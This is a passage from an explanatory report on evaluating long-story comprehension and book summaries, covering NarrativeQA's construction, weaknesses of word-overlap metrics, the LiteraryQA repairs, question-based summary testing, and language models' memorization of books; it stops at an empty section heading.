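The researchers took books from Project Gutenberg and film scripts from the web, then matched them with Wikipedia plot summaries by title. A book and its film version often share a title, so hired workers checked each match. The collection has 783 books and 789 scripts, for a total of 1,572 stories, although the paper's text gives the total as 1,567.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each wrote ten questions and answers based on one summary. They had to imagine testing students who had read the full story but not the summary. Their questions had to be specific and about characters, events and reasons. They could not write yes-or-no questions or ask about the author or the actors. They had to use their own words, and the website stopped them from copying. An answer could be a single word or a short sentence.

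NarrativeQA has about 30 question-answer pairs per story and 46,765 in total. Workers also answered each question a second time from the summary, so that a model's answer could be compared with two reference answers. They judged only 2.3% of the questions unanswerable.

The summaries average about 650 tokens and the stories about 60,000. Questions average ten tokens and answers fewer than five. In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2021) sorted 1,000 of the questions by subject. About 75% concern events. Some of these are about one part of an event, such as who did something or where, and slightly more are about how events are related, such as why one led to another. Only 3% are about the book as a whole, for example its theme or setting.

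In one published example, about the film *Jacob's Ladder*, the question is which injury kills Jacob, and the reference answer is a bayonet wound to the gut. The worker could get this from two sentences of the plot summary. In one, an unseen attacker bayonets Jacob as he flees into the jungle, and in the other, doctors in a triage tent declare him dead.

In the script, these events are far apart. An early scene shows the attacker driving a blade into Jacob's stomach, but it's unclear whether Jacob survives until the end, when a doctor in a field hospital takes off his mask, shakes his head and says, "He's gone." Kočiský and colleagues use the example to show that answers can depend on widely separated passages. But the question reveals that the injury was fatal, so a model could look for Jacob's worst wound and answer from the early scene alone.

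Other questions can be answered from a single paragraph of the book. For the novel *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*, a worker asked in what year Rogers wakes from his sleep. The plot summary states the year. In the book, Rogers explains that he lived his first 29 years between 1898 and 1927 and the other 52 "since 2419", with a period of suspended animation in between. A model has to infer from these dates when he woke.

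### What the shortcut gains and costs

Writing questions from plot summaries saves a great deal of reading. At the reading pace of the labelers in the 2021 book project, a summary takes under three minutes and an average story over four hours. Reading every story once at that pace would have taken more than 6,500 hours, not counting the time to write questions.

The workers also couldn't take a question directly from a paragraph of the book, because they never saw the book's text. One sentence of a plot summary may cover several chapters, so a question about it can require evidence from several places. Kočiský and colleagues checked this by hand for three stories and found that only a few questions closely paraphrased a sentence in the full text, while most required at least several paragraphs to answer. All three stories were films, however, so the check provides little evidence about novels.

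The questions concern what the summary's writer thought worth mentioning, so they are also useful for testing whether a generated summary covers the main plot.

Because the workers wrote their questions from plot summaries, they also could not ask about anything the summaries left out. They wrote 30 questions for a 650-token summary, which is about one for every 22 tokens of summary but only one for every 2,000 tokens of story. The Wikipedia plot summaries that Hicke and colleagues studied left out 22% of the chapters, and questions written from them could not have tested those chapters directly.

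*TVShowGuess* (2022), a test of how well models understand characters, also objects that questions written from a plot summary need explicit evidence in the story, so they require little reasoning beyond connecting a broad description of an event with its details. Few of these questions are about characters. Few are likely to be about a slow change in how two people feel about each other unless the plot summary spells it out. Summarization trees also tend to lose such changes.

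The workers also couldn't check the book, so a mistake in the Wikipedia summary would probably carry over into the question and both reference answers. The second worker's agreement is therefore evidence that the first read the summary correctly, but not that the answer is true of the story.

### Comparing answers word by word

Kočiský and colleagues scored answers automatically, mostly by counting the words they shared with the reference answers. ROUGE-L, as in the BookSum test, starts from the longest word sequence that the two texts share:

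precision = length of the shared sequence / length of the model's answer

recall = length of the shared sequence / length of the reference answer

It combines the two into one score, much as F1 does. Other measures differ in what they count as a match:

| Score | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Exact match | An answer identical to a reference answer |
| F1 | Shared words in any order, balancing precision and recall |
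| BLEU | Words or short phrases in the model's answer that also appear in a reference answer |
| METEOR | Shared words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, with more weight on recall |

Short reference answers make these scores unreliable. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger. The question asks what feature the doors have, and the reference answer is "soundproofed". A model answers that they are heavily soundproofed to prevent the accused from hearing what is behind them. People rated this answer 5 out of 5. It contains the whole reference answer, so recall is perfect, but its ROUGE-L score is only 0.15 out of 1 because most of its words aren't in the reference.

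A correct answer can also share no words with the reference. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two men who are drug dealers come to collect a package. The reference answers name the drug dealers, while the model answers "two men". People again gave this answer full marks, but ROUGE-L and METEOR both gave it 0. METEOR's list of synonyms doesn't help, because only the story connects the two descriptions.

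Wrong answers can score too well. In an example from *MOCHA*, Taylor gives Kendall a raise. The right answer, "Taylor appreciates Kendall," and the wrong answer, "Kendall appreciates Taylor," get the same F1 score because they contain the same words. This is a serious weakness in a test on novels, where models often confuse who did what to whom.

### The first results

The table gives ROUGE-L scores on NarrativeQA's test questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. In "span prediction", the model picks a start and an end point in the text and answers with the words between them.

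| Who or what answered | With the plot summary | With the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Model that saw only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Model that picked words from the text one at a time | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Span prediction | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Program that searched the text for the known answer | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| People | 57.0 | not measured |

Span prediction's score fell from 36 to 6 on full stories, below that of a model given no story text. That model had no prior knowledge of the books and had probably just learned what answers to each kind of question tend to look like.

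The fall in scores doesn't measure how much harder a book is to understand than its summary. No model in 2017 could process a whole story, so a search program first selected 200-token passages. The program searched with the correct answer during training but with the question during testing, so the models were trained on better passages than they were tested on. Kočiský and colleagues also suspect that span prediction suffered because the stories share so few words with questions written from summaries.

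The program that was given the reference answers gives some idea of how much the wording matters. It only had to find the words closest to a reference answer, not understand the text, yet it scored ten points lower when it searched the stories instead of the summaries. About 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summary, compared with about 30% in the story.

The human score of 57 measures how closely the two workers' answers to the same question matched when both had the plot summary. Two correct answers can be worded differently, so the score depends more on wording than on how well people understood the text. Nobody answered the questions from the full stories. Someone who had read the book might well score below 57, because they would know details that the summary leaves out and might describe events in other words.

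The comparison also favors models, because a model's answer could match either of two reference answers, while the human answer could match only one. Mou and colleagues later trained a model that scored 66.9 with the plot summaries, nearly ten points above the human figure. Part of that lead probably comes from the extra reference answer, and part from training on thousands of the workers' answers, which would teach a model to phrase its answers as the workers did.

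Kočiský and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't depend on wording. A model ranks all of the roughly 30 answers for a story, and its score is 1/r, where r is the rank of the right answer. Random ranking would average 0.13. The best model given the full stories averaged 0.18, less than the 0.20 of the model that saw only the question. Ranking in this form is a weak test because many of the other answers can't fit the question, such as the name of a city when the question asks who stole the money.

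Scores on full stories rose slowly after that. *ReadTwice* (Zemlyanskiy, Pham and colleagues, 2021) reached 23.3 with a model that reads a book in segments, stores information about the people and places in each, and then rereads every segment with access to what it stored. Without access to other segments, the model's score on a separate set of questions fell only slightly, from 22.7 to 21.9. Either few questions depended on distant passages or the model was poor at combining information from them.

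Mou and colleagues raised the score to 29.2 in the same year. When they let the search program use the correct answer to find passages, the score rose to 39.3, so finding the evidence was a large part of the problem. Their model still did far better with the summaries, scoring 66.9. Questions about causes were the hardest.

A published NarrativeQA score may not measure how well a model reads books. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, used only the plot summaries, with one question per story. A high score there shows that a model can answer questions about a text of 650 tokens.

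### Repairing the questions

For *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) checked all 177 books in the test set by hand and found many faults, including eight books paired with a summary of a different work. Those eight books accounted for 320 questions, about 6% of the test questions about books. A model that read one of these books perfectly would still get nearly every question about it wrong.

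The researchers removed these books and limited the rest to prose narratives. They then removed duplicate questions and had a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, correct the remaining pairs:

| What remained after each step | Stories | Question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 355 | 10,557 |
| Film scripts removed | 177 | 5,350 |
| Plays removed | 157 | 4,777 |
| Other texts that don't tell a story removed | 146 | 4,543 |
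| Books with the wrong summary removed | 138 | 4,223 |
| Duplicate questions removed | 138 | 4,098 |
| Pairs with both question and answer rewritten removed | 138 | 3,790 |
| New duplicates removed | 138 | 3,785 |

They also removed from the books any web formatting, license notices and other text that wasn't part of the story, which shortened the average book by about 3,000 tokens.

The model modified 1,608 pairs, or 38% of the 4,223 left after the researchers filtered the books. Some corrections fixed real errors. One question asked why a new ship came from Liverpool, but the summary mentions a new crew. Another asked how a character called Zuleika chose to leave Oxford, and one reference answer was "All of the undergraduate students."

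But fewer than 38% of the pairs were faulty. Two of the researchers checked 583 of the original pairs, and one found 80% of the questions acceptable while the other found 85% acceptable. Many of the model's changes merely reworded an acceptable question or answer. In one case, the model replaced "Aunt and uncle" with a full sentence naming both relatives.

The two researchers also checked 176 of the modified pairs. About 95% of the corrections were right when the model had changed only the question or only the answer, but only 65% were right when it had changed both, so the researchers dropped all pairs in which both had changed.

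Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote some of the reference answers, which may have biased the scores in its favor. After the corrections, its ROUGE-L score on the same 138 books rose from 21.7 to 25.3, moving it ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which stayed at about 23. Bonomo and colleagues see the higher scores as a sign that the corrections removed errors. That may be partly true, but it wouldn't explain why Gemini gained almost nothing. Claude may also have gained because the corrected reference answers were worded more like its own.

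In *LitSeg*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of dividing books into passages, using LiteraryQA and another set of questions about books. When they checked both sets by hand, they still found ambiguous questions, questions with false premises, and reference answers that gave only one of several correct answers. One question asked how some characters had persuaded someone to pay them in gold, although in the story they were the ones who paid.

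### Which scores agree with people

Bonomo and colleagues also tested how well different automatic scores agree with human ratings. They gave 500 of the repaired questions to seven models, and two of the researchers rated all 3,500 answers from 1 to 5. They ranked the models by average human rating and used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with the one produced by each automatic score.

Three of the scoring methods used a language model as a judge. The judge received the question, the reference answers and the tested model's answer, and in a second version it also received the plot summary. People also rated the answers both with and without the summary.

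| Scoring method | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| F1 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| Exact match | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.07 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| METEOR | 0.44 | 0.14 to 0.81 |
| Prometheus 2, without the plot summary | 0.45 | −0.05 to 0.88 |
| Prometheus 2, with the plot summary | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1, with the plot summary | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
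| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the plot summary | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.90 |

Prometheus 2 is a small model trained specifically to grade answers. When given the plot summary, it ranked about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as people did (a tau of 0.69). METEOR agreed with human rankings on about 72% of pairs and ROUGE-L on about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The intervals are wide because seven models form only 21 pairs. METEOR could be as good as the best judge, and the data can't show which judge is best. The results for ROUGE-L are clearer, since the top of its interval is only 0.39.

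Without the plot summary, Prometheus 2 did no better than METEOR. All three judges did better with the summary, probably because it let them accept a correct answer that neither reference answer contained.

The scores of individual models show how badly word overlap can misrank them. NExtLong, a small model, scored highest on ROUGE-L, with 42 out of 100, but Prometheus 2 rated its answers lowest. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first according to Prometheus 2 but second to last on ROUGE-L. Answer length probably explains much of the disagreement. Bonomo and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, F1 and BERTScore favored answers about as long as the reference answers, which average only four tokens, so a model that explains its answer loses points even if the explanation is right.

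Earlier studies had found closer agreement between word-overlap scores and human ratings. In 2019, Chen and colleagues reported correlations of 0.71 for ROUGE-L and 0.75 for METEOR on individual NarrativeQA answers. But all the answers came from one model, which worked from plot summaries and could copy words from them. Bonomo and colleagues point out that this made its answers unusually similar to the reference answers. In *MOCHA*, which used answers from several sources, the correlations on NarrativeQA were lower, at 0.50 for ROUGE-L and 0.62 for METEOR. A small model trained on human ratings reached 0.74.

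Word overlap can work well on other kinds of questions, despite the low figure for LiteraryQA. *CUS-QA* (2025) found correlations above 0.85 between ROUGE-L and people's judgments of which systems better answered questions about local knowledge. But ROUGE-L is a poor choice for comparing models whose answers differ a lot in length and style.

Zhang and colleagues provide a second check of the metrics on stories. They scored nine ways of dividing a book by how well a model could then answer LiteraryQA's questions. They also asked three literature students who knew the books to compare the answers with those from a tenth method, and the students' preferences give a rough ranking of the nine. Accuracy scores from a language model ordered 30 of the 36 possible pairs of methods the same way the students did, compared with 29 for METEOR and 23 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L did better here than in the test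 with seven models, perhaps because the answers were more alike in style. METEOR again came close to the model judge, and it costs much less to run.

### The plot summary still decides what is true

LiteraryQA revised the questions and answers to agree better with the plot summaries, but didn't check the summaries against the books, except to make sure that each described the right one. Under its guidelines, a question is acceptable only if the summary alone is enough to answer it, and an answer is acceptable only if it contains nothing beyond the summary. If a Wikipedia editor got an event wrong and a worker happened to write a question that fits the novel better, the correction step could replace a true statement with a false one.

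The human ratings have the same limit. A correct answer got 4 instead of 5 if it included minor details that the rater couldn't verify from the reference answers or the summary, and 3 if those details were major. A model could therefore lose points for a true detail from the book that the plot summary omits. People and the best judge agreed closely partly because both relied on the same 650-token summaries.

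A reference answer can contain very little. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the question is what will prove Clifford's innocence in Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables*, and the reference answer is "New evidence in the crime." In the novel, a judge dies in almost the same way as the uncle whom Clifford supposedly murdered, but without the suspicious circumstances. An answer that explains this is much better than the reference but shares hardly any words with it. A grader who had only the reference answer would have no way to confirm it.

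For that reason, Zhang and colleagues gave the students the whole book and told them that the reference answers might be wrong. The students judged answers on accuracy first, and chose the more informative of two accurate answers. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 over 1,500 comparisons. This method makes the book the standard for correct answers again, but it also brings back the expense that Kočiský and colleagues had avoided, because it needs people who know the books to compare answers one pair at a time.

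## Answering questions from a generated summary to test the summary

Questions like those in NarrativeQA can also test a summary. A second model reads only the generated summary and tries to answer questions about the story. If the summary kept the important parts of the story, the model should get most of them right. Once someone has written the questions and answers, nobody has to read the book to test a summary. Each question the model can't answer also points to something specific the summary may have left out.

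### Questions about news articles

The idea of testing a summary by answering questions from it comes from work on news. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure now known as SummaQA. A program hides a name in a sentence from the article, and a model looks in the summary for the missing name. An older measure, APES, took its sentences from a human-written summary, which SummaQA doesn't need because it uses the article.

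People had rated summaries of 100 news articles for relevance and readability. The probability the answering model gave the right answer had a rank correlation of 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-L. Its correlation with readability was 0.33, so the score reflects how clearly a summary is written as well as what it contains.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, reversed the test to look for false statements. Their measure, QAGS, generates questions from the summary, answers them from both the summary and the article, and compares the answers. In their example, a rugby report mentions that Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, but the summary credits Kevin Sinfield, so the question of who scored his first try gets two different answers. On one news collection, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55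 with people's judgments of factual consistency, compared with 0.24 for ROUGE-L. On another, where the summaries reworded the articles more, the correlations were 0.17 for QAGS and 0.09 for ROUGE-L.

Questions based on the source mainly reveal what a summary omits, while questions based on the summary reveal its false statements. Wu and colleagues used NarrativeQA's ready-made questions, which mainly test for omissions. They could not run SummaQA on BookSum because SummaQA needs summaries matched to individual paragraphs.

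### The NarrativeQA test

The answering model was UnifiedQA, an off-the-shelf question-answering model with 3 billion parameters. It read either the final summary of a story or all the depth-1 summaries joined. The summarizing model had not been trained to answer questions and did not see the questions used in the test.

| What the system read | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-1 summaries by the larger model, trained on the full tree | 21.0 | 10.5 |
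| Depth-1 summaries by the larger model, trained on the first subtree | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Depth-1 summaries by the smaller model, trained on the full tree | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Final summary by the larger model, trained on the full tree | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| Full story (ReadTwice) | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| Passages retrieved from the full story (best earlier system) | 32.0 | 11.1 |

The paper's online abstract describes these results as state of the art, but the revised paper describes them as competitive, which fits the numbers better. The summaries scored well below the best earlier system and slightly below ReadTwice on ROUGE-L. On METEOR, they nearly matched the best system and clearly beat ReadTwice. Bonomo and colleagues found that METEOR agrees better with people on these questions, so the ROUGE-L gap is probably too large. However, the best earlier system had about a hundred times fewer parameters.

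The scores also ranked the summarizing models much as people who had read the whole books did. The larger model scored higher than the smaller one, and training on the first subtree worked about as well as training on the full tree. This agreement is encouraging, but three models are too few to show that the test ranks summarizers reliably.

The final summary scored lower than the depth-1 summaries because the last merge dropped some of the answers. It was also limited to 384 tokens, while the joined depth-1 summaries averaged about 700 tokens on BookSum. The readers of the 40 books judged how well a summary used its length, but the question-answering test gives a longer text a higher score if it contains more answers.

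Wu and colleagues added two controls. They gave UnifiedQA an empty text to set a floor for the scores, since it could then answer correctly only by guessing or using prior knowledge, and the Wikipedia plot summary to set a ceiling. GPT-3 would have been a poor answering model for this test because it did very well without any summary.

Smaller versions of UnifiedQA, the answering model, did substantially worse with the same summaries, and even with the Wikipedia ones. Larger versions showed no such advantage when given an empty text, so they were probably better at using the summaries rather than remembering more books. A low score can therefore mean that the answering model missed an answer that was in the summary.

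In QAGS, a better answering model did not make the scores agree more with human judgments. Across three models whose scores on a standard set of questions ranged from 76 to 84, the correlation with human judgments fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.51. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two results measure different things. A weak answering model can lower the score of every summary and still rank the summaries correctly. QAGS also compares two answers by the same model, so some of the model's mistakes may cancel out. Even so, scores from different answering models are not comparable.

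### Giving the tree the question

Wu and colleagues also tried giving the summarizing model the question in advance. At every node, they prompted it to answer the question from the text it had, or to summarize any relevant information if it found no answer. The output at the top of the tree was an answer, usually with some leftover summary around it.

The researchers judged a sample of 100 results themselves. Of the trees generated with the question, 29 contained a clearly correct answer, and in another eight the answer was partly correct or could be inferred. For ordinary trees, the figures were 10 and 12. Neither method could have reached 100, because a substantial share of the questions seemed to belong to a different book.

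The model and the way of splitting the text were the same, so many of the ordinary trees must have failed because the model had no indication of what to keep. When given the question in advance, it could find the fact in a passage and carry it through several merges. This is direct evidence of how much coverage suffers when a model summarizes a story without being told which details will matter.

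Passing a question down the tree requires running the whole tree again for each question, however. Answering all 30 or so of NarrativeQA's questions about a typical book this way would take about 6,700 node outputs instead of 224. The method also assumes that the person supervising the model knows what to ask. Someone who wants to know whether a report mentions a particular risk can pass that question down the tree, but someone who doesn't know which risks to look for still needs a general summary.

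A compromise is to tell the model the subject but not the question. In *BookAsSumQA*, Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models write a separate summary of each book, up to 300 tokens long, for each of 14 genres, such as romance or crime. They tested each summary with five questions on its genre. With GPT-4o mini, merging summaries scored slightly better across 30 books than updating a running summary (METEOR scores of 19.5 and 18.8). The score for merging fell from 21.9 on books under 20,000 words to 17.7 on those over 200,000.

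### What the questions reward

The results of such a test depend on where its questions come from. NarrativeQA's questions come from Wikipedia plot summaries, so they favor generated summaries that resemble Wikipedia's. This partly explains the ceiling on scores. A summary that explained a novel better than Wikipedia but chose different events would probably score lower. *Select and Summarize* (2024) has the same problem with film scripts, because it generates its questions from the reference summaries. Its best system reached an average F1 of 29.4 out of 100, which measures how much information the summary shares with the reference rather than how well it covers the film.

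Generating questions from the book itself avoids this but makes importance harder to judge. *BookAsSumQA* had a model read 1,200 characters of text at a time, list relationships between people or other entities in the story, and score the importance of each from 1 to 10. Scores for recurring relationships were added together, and only relationships with a total of at least 10 could become questions. This works well for a long marriage or feud, but a secret that comes up once qualifies only if the model gives it a 10 after seeing just a paragraph or two. The test can therefore overlook the same details as the summaries, those whose importance becomes clear only later in the book.

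Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Span Question-Answering*, instead gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the whole book and asked for questions that require evidence from many parts of it. They used the questions to test models, but such questions would suit tests of summaries too. Their results also show why the empty-text control matters. Without any text, the model correctly answered only 27.3% of the questions about *The Wild Huntress*, a little-known novel, but 87.7% of those about *Les Misérables*, so even a perfect summary of *Les Misérables* could hardly improve the model's score.

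The answering model can also fill gaps in a summary with its own knowledge. In an example from Wu and colleagues, UnifiedQA answered that a story was set in England, although the summary mentioned only London. That inference is reasonable, but it is hard to separate ordinary inference from prior knowledge of the book.

*LCFO* (2024) uses people instead of an answering model. They read the summary and mark, for each of up to 15 questions, whether it states, strongly implies or logically entails the answer. They don't need to have read the source for this step, so for a novel it would require far less reading than judging the summary against the whole book.

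Even with human answerers, the test would miss errors that no question covers. For the model's summary of *In an Instant*, a question about who died in the crash would catch the mix-up of Mo and Finn but not the mistake about whose brother Oz is. The score also doesn't show whether the summary contains invented scenes or whether it reads as a story or a list of events. Adding questions drawn from the summary, as QAGS does, would catch more false statements, but a person or a model would then have to find the answers in the book.

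### Revising a summary until it passes

Questions can also guide revision. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), some models write a summary while others write a quiz of 30 questions about the source. Another model takes the quiz using only the summary, and the summary writers use its mistakes to revise. On film scripts, removing the quiz lowered ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, from 41.6 to 39.5 when three models worked on each part of the task, and from 39.3 to 34.3 when one did.

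At first, the quiz questions clustered around the beginning and end of each script. By the third round, they were more evenly spread, so the revisions could fix gaps in the middle that the first quiz would have missed. If the questions are uneven, the quiz writer may neglect the same parts of a book as the summarizer, and the summary would pass despite its gaps.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also turns unanswered questions into instructions for revising a summary. For patent summaries with low coverage, revision raised the share of questions answered from 43% to 79%. But the researchers measured this gain with the same kind of questions that had guided the revision, so it doesn't show how much people would prefer the new summaries. On scientific papers, revision raised coverage from 53% to 59% but lowered the consistency score from 0.78 to 0.73, because adding missing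 content gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

### Agreement with human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues also make the broadest recent comparison of question scores with human ratings. A model writes 6 to 12 questions about a document, and the coverage score is the share of them it can answer from the summary. The table shows the agreement between the scores and people's ratings, measured by Kendall's tau. QuestEval is an older measure that uses questions about both the source and the summary.

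| Texts | QuestEval | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Scientific papers | −0.27 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Patents | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| News | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Reddit posts | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

A tau of 0.52 means the scores ordered about 76% of pairs the same way people did. The larger model did better on every collection, so the choice of model can affect the ranking of summaries as well as the level of their scores. Because the same model wrote and answered the questions, the table can't show whether the larger model was better at writing them, answering them, or both.

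These results are only moderately encouraging for testing book summaries. They cover just 17 reports and 17 papers, with summaries by 12 systems, so the estimates are rough. People also judged whether each sentence in those summaries was relevant, which doesn't directly measure what was missing. The documents probably averaged closer to 5,000 words, a small fraction of a novel. The paper gives an average of about 27,000 words, but this looks like a count of characters, because the paper also lists an average of 227 words for Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues kept under 48 tokens.

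Three people also checked the questions and answers. They found that 92% of the questions were about key information, but only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. When the model replied that a text contained no answer, it was wrong 12.5% of the time. These errors made up about 12 of the 390 answers checked, so incomplete question sets seem to be a bigger problem than missed answers.

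The closest comparison for novels comes from Deng and colleagues, whose automatic scoring agreed with experts over 90% of the time. But the model was given each of the 814 questions before it wrote, and the experts could check each response against one short section. The result supports grading answers to known questions this way, but not using questions to score a general summary. The human test of the quiz method used no novels either. Five doctoral students compared summaries of 20 research papers and preferred the quiz method's to GPT-4o's in 88% of cases, or 65% after the researchers shortened them.

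Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, judge a measure by how well it separates models. They divide questions into main and supporting ones and penalize summaries that answer too many of the latter:

score = share of main questions answered × (1 − share of supporting questions answered)

A summary that answers 80% of the main questions and 20% of the supporting ones gets a score of 0.64. If it answered 70% of the supporting ones, it would get only 0.24. On legal contracts, this score ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across eight models, while a model judge's faithfulness ratings differed by less than 0.06.

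A wide range of scores is useful only if better summaries score higher, and the researchers had no human preferences to check this against. On another collection, made up of screenshot descriptions, the human-written summaries scored 0.60, below those of all eight models. Either people wrote worse summaries than every model, or the formula lowers scores for details that the writers had good reason to include.

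Nobody seems to have tested whether question scores for general summaries of whole novels agree with ratings from people who have read the novels. Much of the material already exists, because Wu and colleagues published the summaries from the 40-book test and the readers' ratings. Someone who knows one of those books could write questions without looking at its summaries, then check whether readers gave higher ratings to the summaries that answer more of them.

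## When the model already knows the book

A large language model's training data may include the novel it is tested on, or study guides, reviews and plot summaries about it. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can name the murderer in its final summary even if the intermediate summaries in the summarization tree omit the clues.

Contamination can also help in a way that is harder to see. A model trained on essays about a mystery novel may keep a small but important detail in a leaf summary where a model new to the book would drop it. Every statement in the summary still comes from the text, even though the model relied on memory to choose what to keep. Local judgments are least effective at teaching a model what to include, so testing on a famous book can hide the main weakness of the tree.

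These tests use books as a stand-in for work that nobody has checked yet. Such work has no study guides, so it matters whether the model got its summary of *Emma* from the text or from what it already knew, even if someone who only wants the summary won't mind.

### What GPT-3 knew in 2021

Wu and colleagues encountered the problem when they tried GPT-3 as the answering model for NarrativeQA. They gave it a few example questions and answers but no summaries, and it still beat the best published results on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it came extremely close.

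Memory probably doesn't explain all of this, since the examples also showed GPT-3 how short the answers should be. But the 2017 model that saw only the questions scored 13.2 on ROUGE-L, far below the 32.0 of the best system of 2021, so much of GPT-3's score probably came from the text it was trained on. That training data may even have included the Wikipedia plot summaries the questions were based on.

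The book summaries contained outside knowledge too. In one, the model used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which the passage didn't mention. The researchers then renamed many characters in *Harry Potter*, including Voldemort, and had the model summarize the altered book. The model still turned "you-know-who" back into "Voldemort".

Prior knowledge can also make a summary worse, so contamination can raise or lower its rating. One of the 40 test books, *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, is a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and a labeler noticed that the model mentioned characters who appear only in the trilogy.

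Bonomo and colleagues checked for prior knowledge in their tests on LiteraryQA. Seven models answered questions with the full book, with a plot summary, and with only the title (a closed-book test). Having only the title limited their performance, while the plot summaries made the task easiest. But five of the seven models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and small models generally remember less, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

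### How much of a book models remember

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested which novels GPT-4 knew by asking it to fill in missing names. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained one character's name, which they hid, and no other names. One of the researchers tried the same task using only the passages and got none right. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

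| Books | Names GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% |
| Average of 91 novels from before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Average of science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Average of bestsellers since 1924 | 3.3% |
| Average of romance novels | 2.9% |
| Average of novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

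GPT-4 did better on books whose text appears more often on the web. The rank correlation between its accuracy and the number of Google results for phrases from a book was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Much of the copyrighted text was on review sites and in study guides, so a model can learn about a novel without training on the whole book.

Familiarity with a book helped GPT-4 with some tasks more than others. Its error in estimating a book's publication year from a 250-word passage averaged 0.6 years for the most familiar tenth of books and 14.5 years for the least familiar tenth. Its accuracy in estimating how much time passes in the story during a passage did not clearly differ between the two groups. Contamination may therefore distort results on questions about a whole book more than on summaries of single passages.

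Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much exact text models remember. They tested 14 models on 200 books from a collection that several of the models had trained on. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

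Each factor is the probability of one token, given everything before it. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the product would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, then worked out how much of the book those passages covered.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorized about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book and 49% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 2% of most of the books tested. It reproduced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book when given the first few words. Two other models of similar size had memorized only 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*, so a book can be a reasonable test for one model and a poor one for another. Newer versions of Llama had typically memorized more than older versions of similar size.

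Commercial models also memorize books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reproduce 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 could reproduce 70%, but most experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

These figures understate the problem for tests on books, because a model can know a book's plot without remembering any of its sentences. Du, Hu and colleagues (*SagaScale*, 2026) had a model write 11,584 questions about 103 novels, using the text and encyclopedia articles about the books. They removed every question that at least one of four leading models could answer without the book. This removed most of the questions, and only 1,124 were left after all the checks. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that models know far more about the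 plots of well-known novels than the exact-text figures imply.

### Famous books and new books

The trade-off between finding readers and avoiding contamination differs by kind of text:

| Kind of text | Who can judge the result | Free reference summaries | What models probably know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic or long-standing bestseller | Many people | Study guides, Wikipedia | A great deal |
| Obscure old novel | Hardly anyone | Few | Less, but hard to be sure |
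| New novel | Paid readers | Few at first | Little, until the next training run |
| Unpublished story | The author | None | Nothing about the story itself |

This trade-off is hard to avoid because popular books attract study guides and reviews, which give researchers free reference summaries but also teach models the plot.

Using obscure old novels may not avoid this problem, because companies are now seeking such books for training. In *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (Ryan, Summers and Yu, 2026), a reporter describes tracing a shipment of rare books to an Amazon warehouse for AI training. Liu (2026) reports in *AI companies are reportedly shredding millions of books* that companies buy books through middlemen, then scan and destroy them. A model doesn't necessarily remember everything it trains on, as the low figures for most of the 200 books show. But researchers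 can't assume that a model doesn't know a novel just because nobody discusses it online. They would also still have to pay someone to read it.

### Recent books

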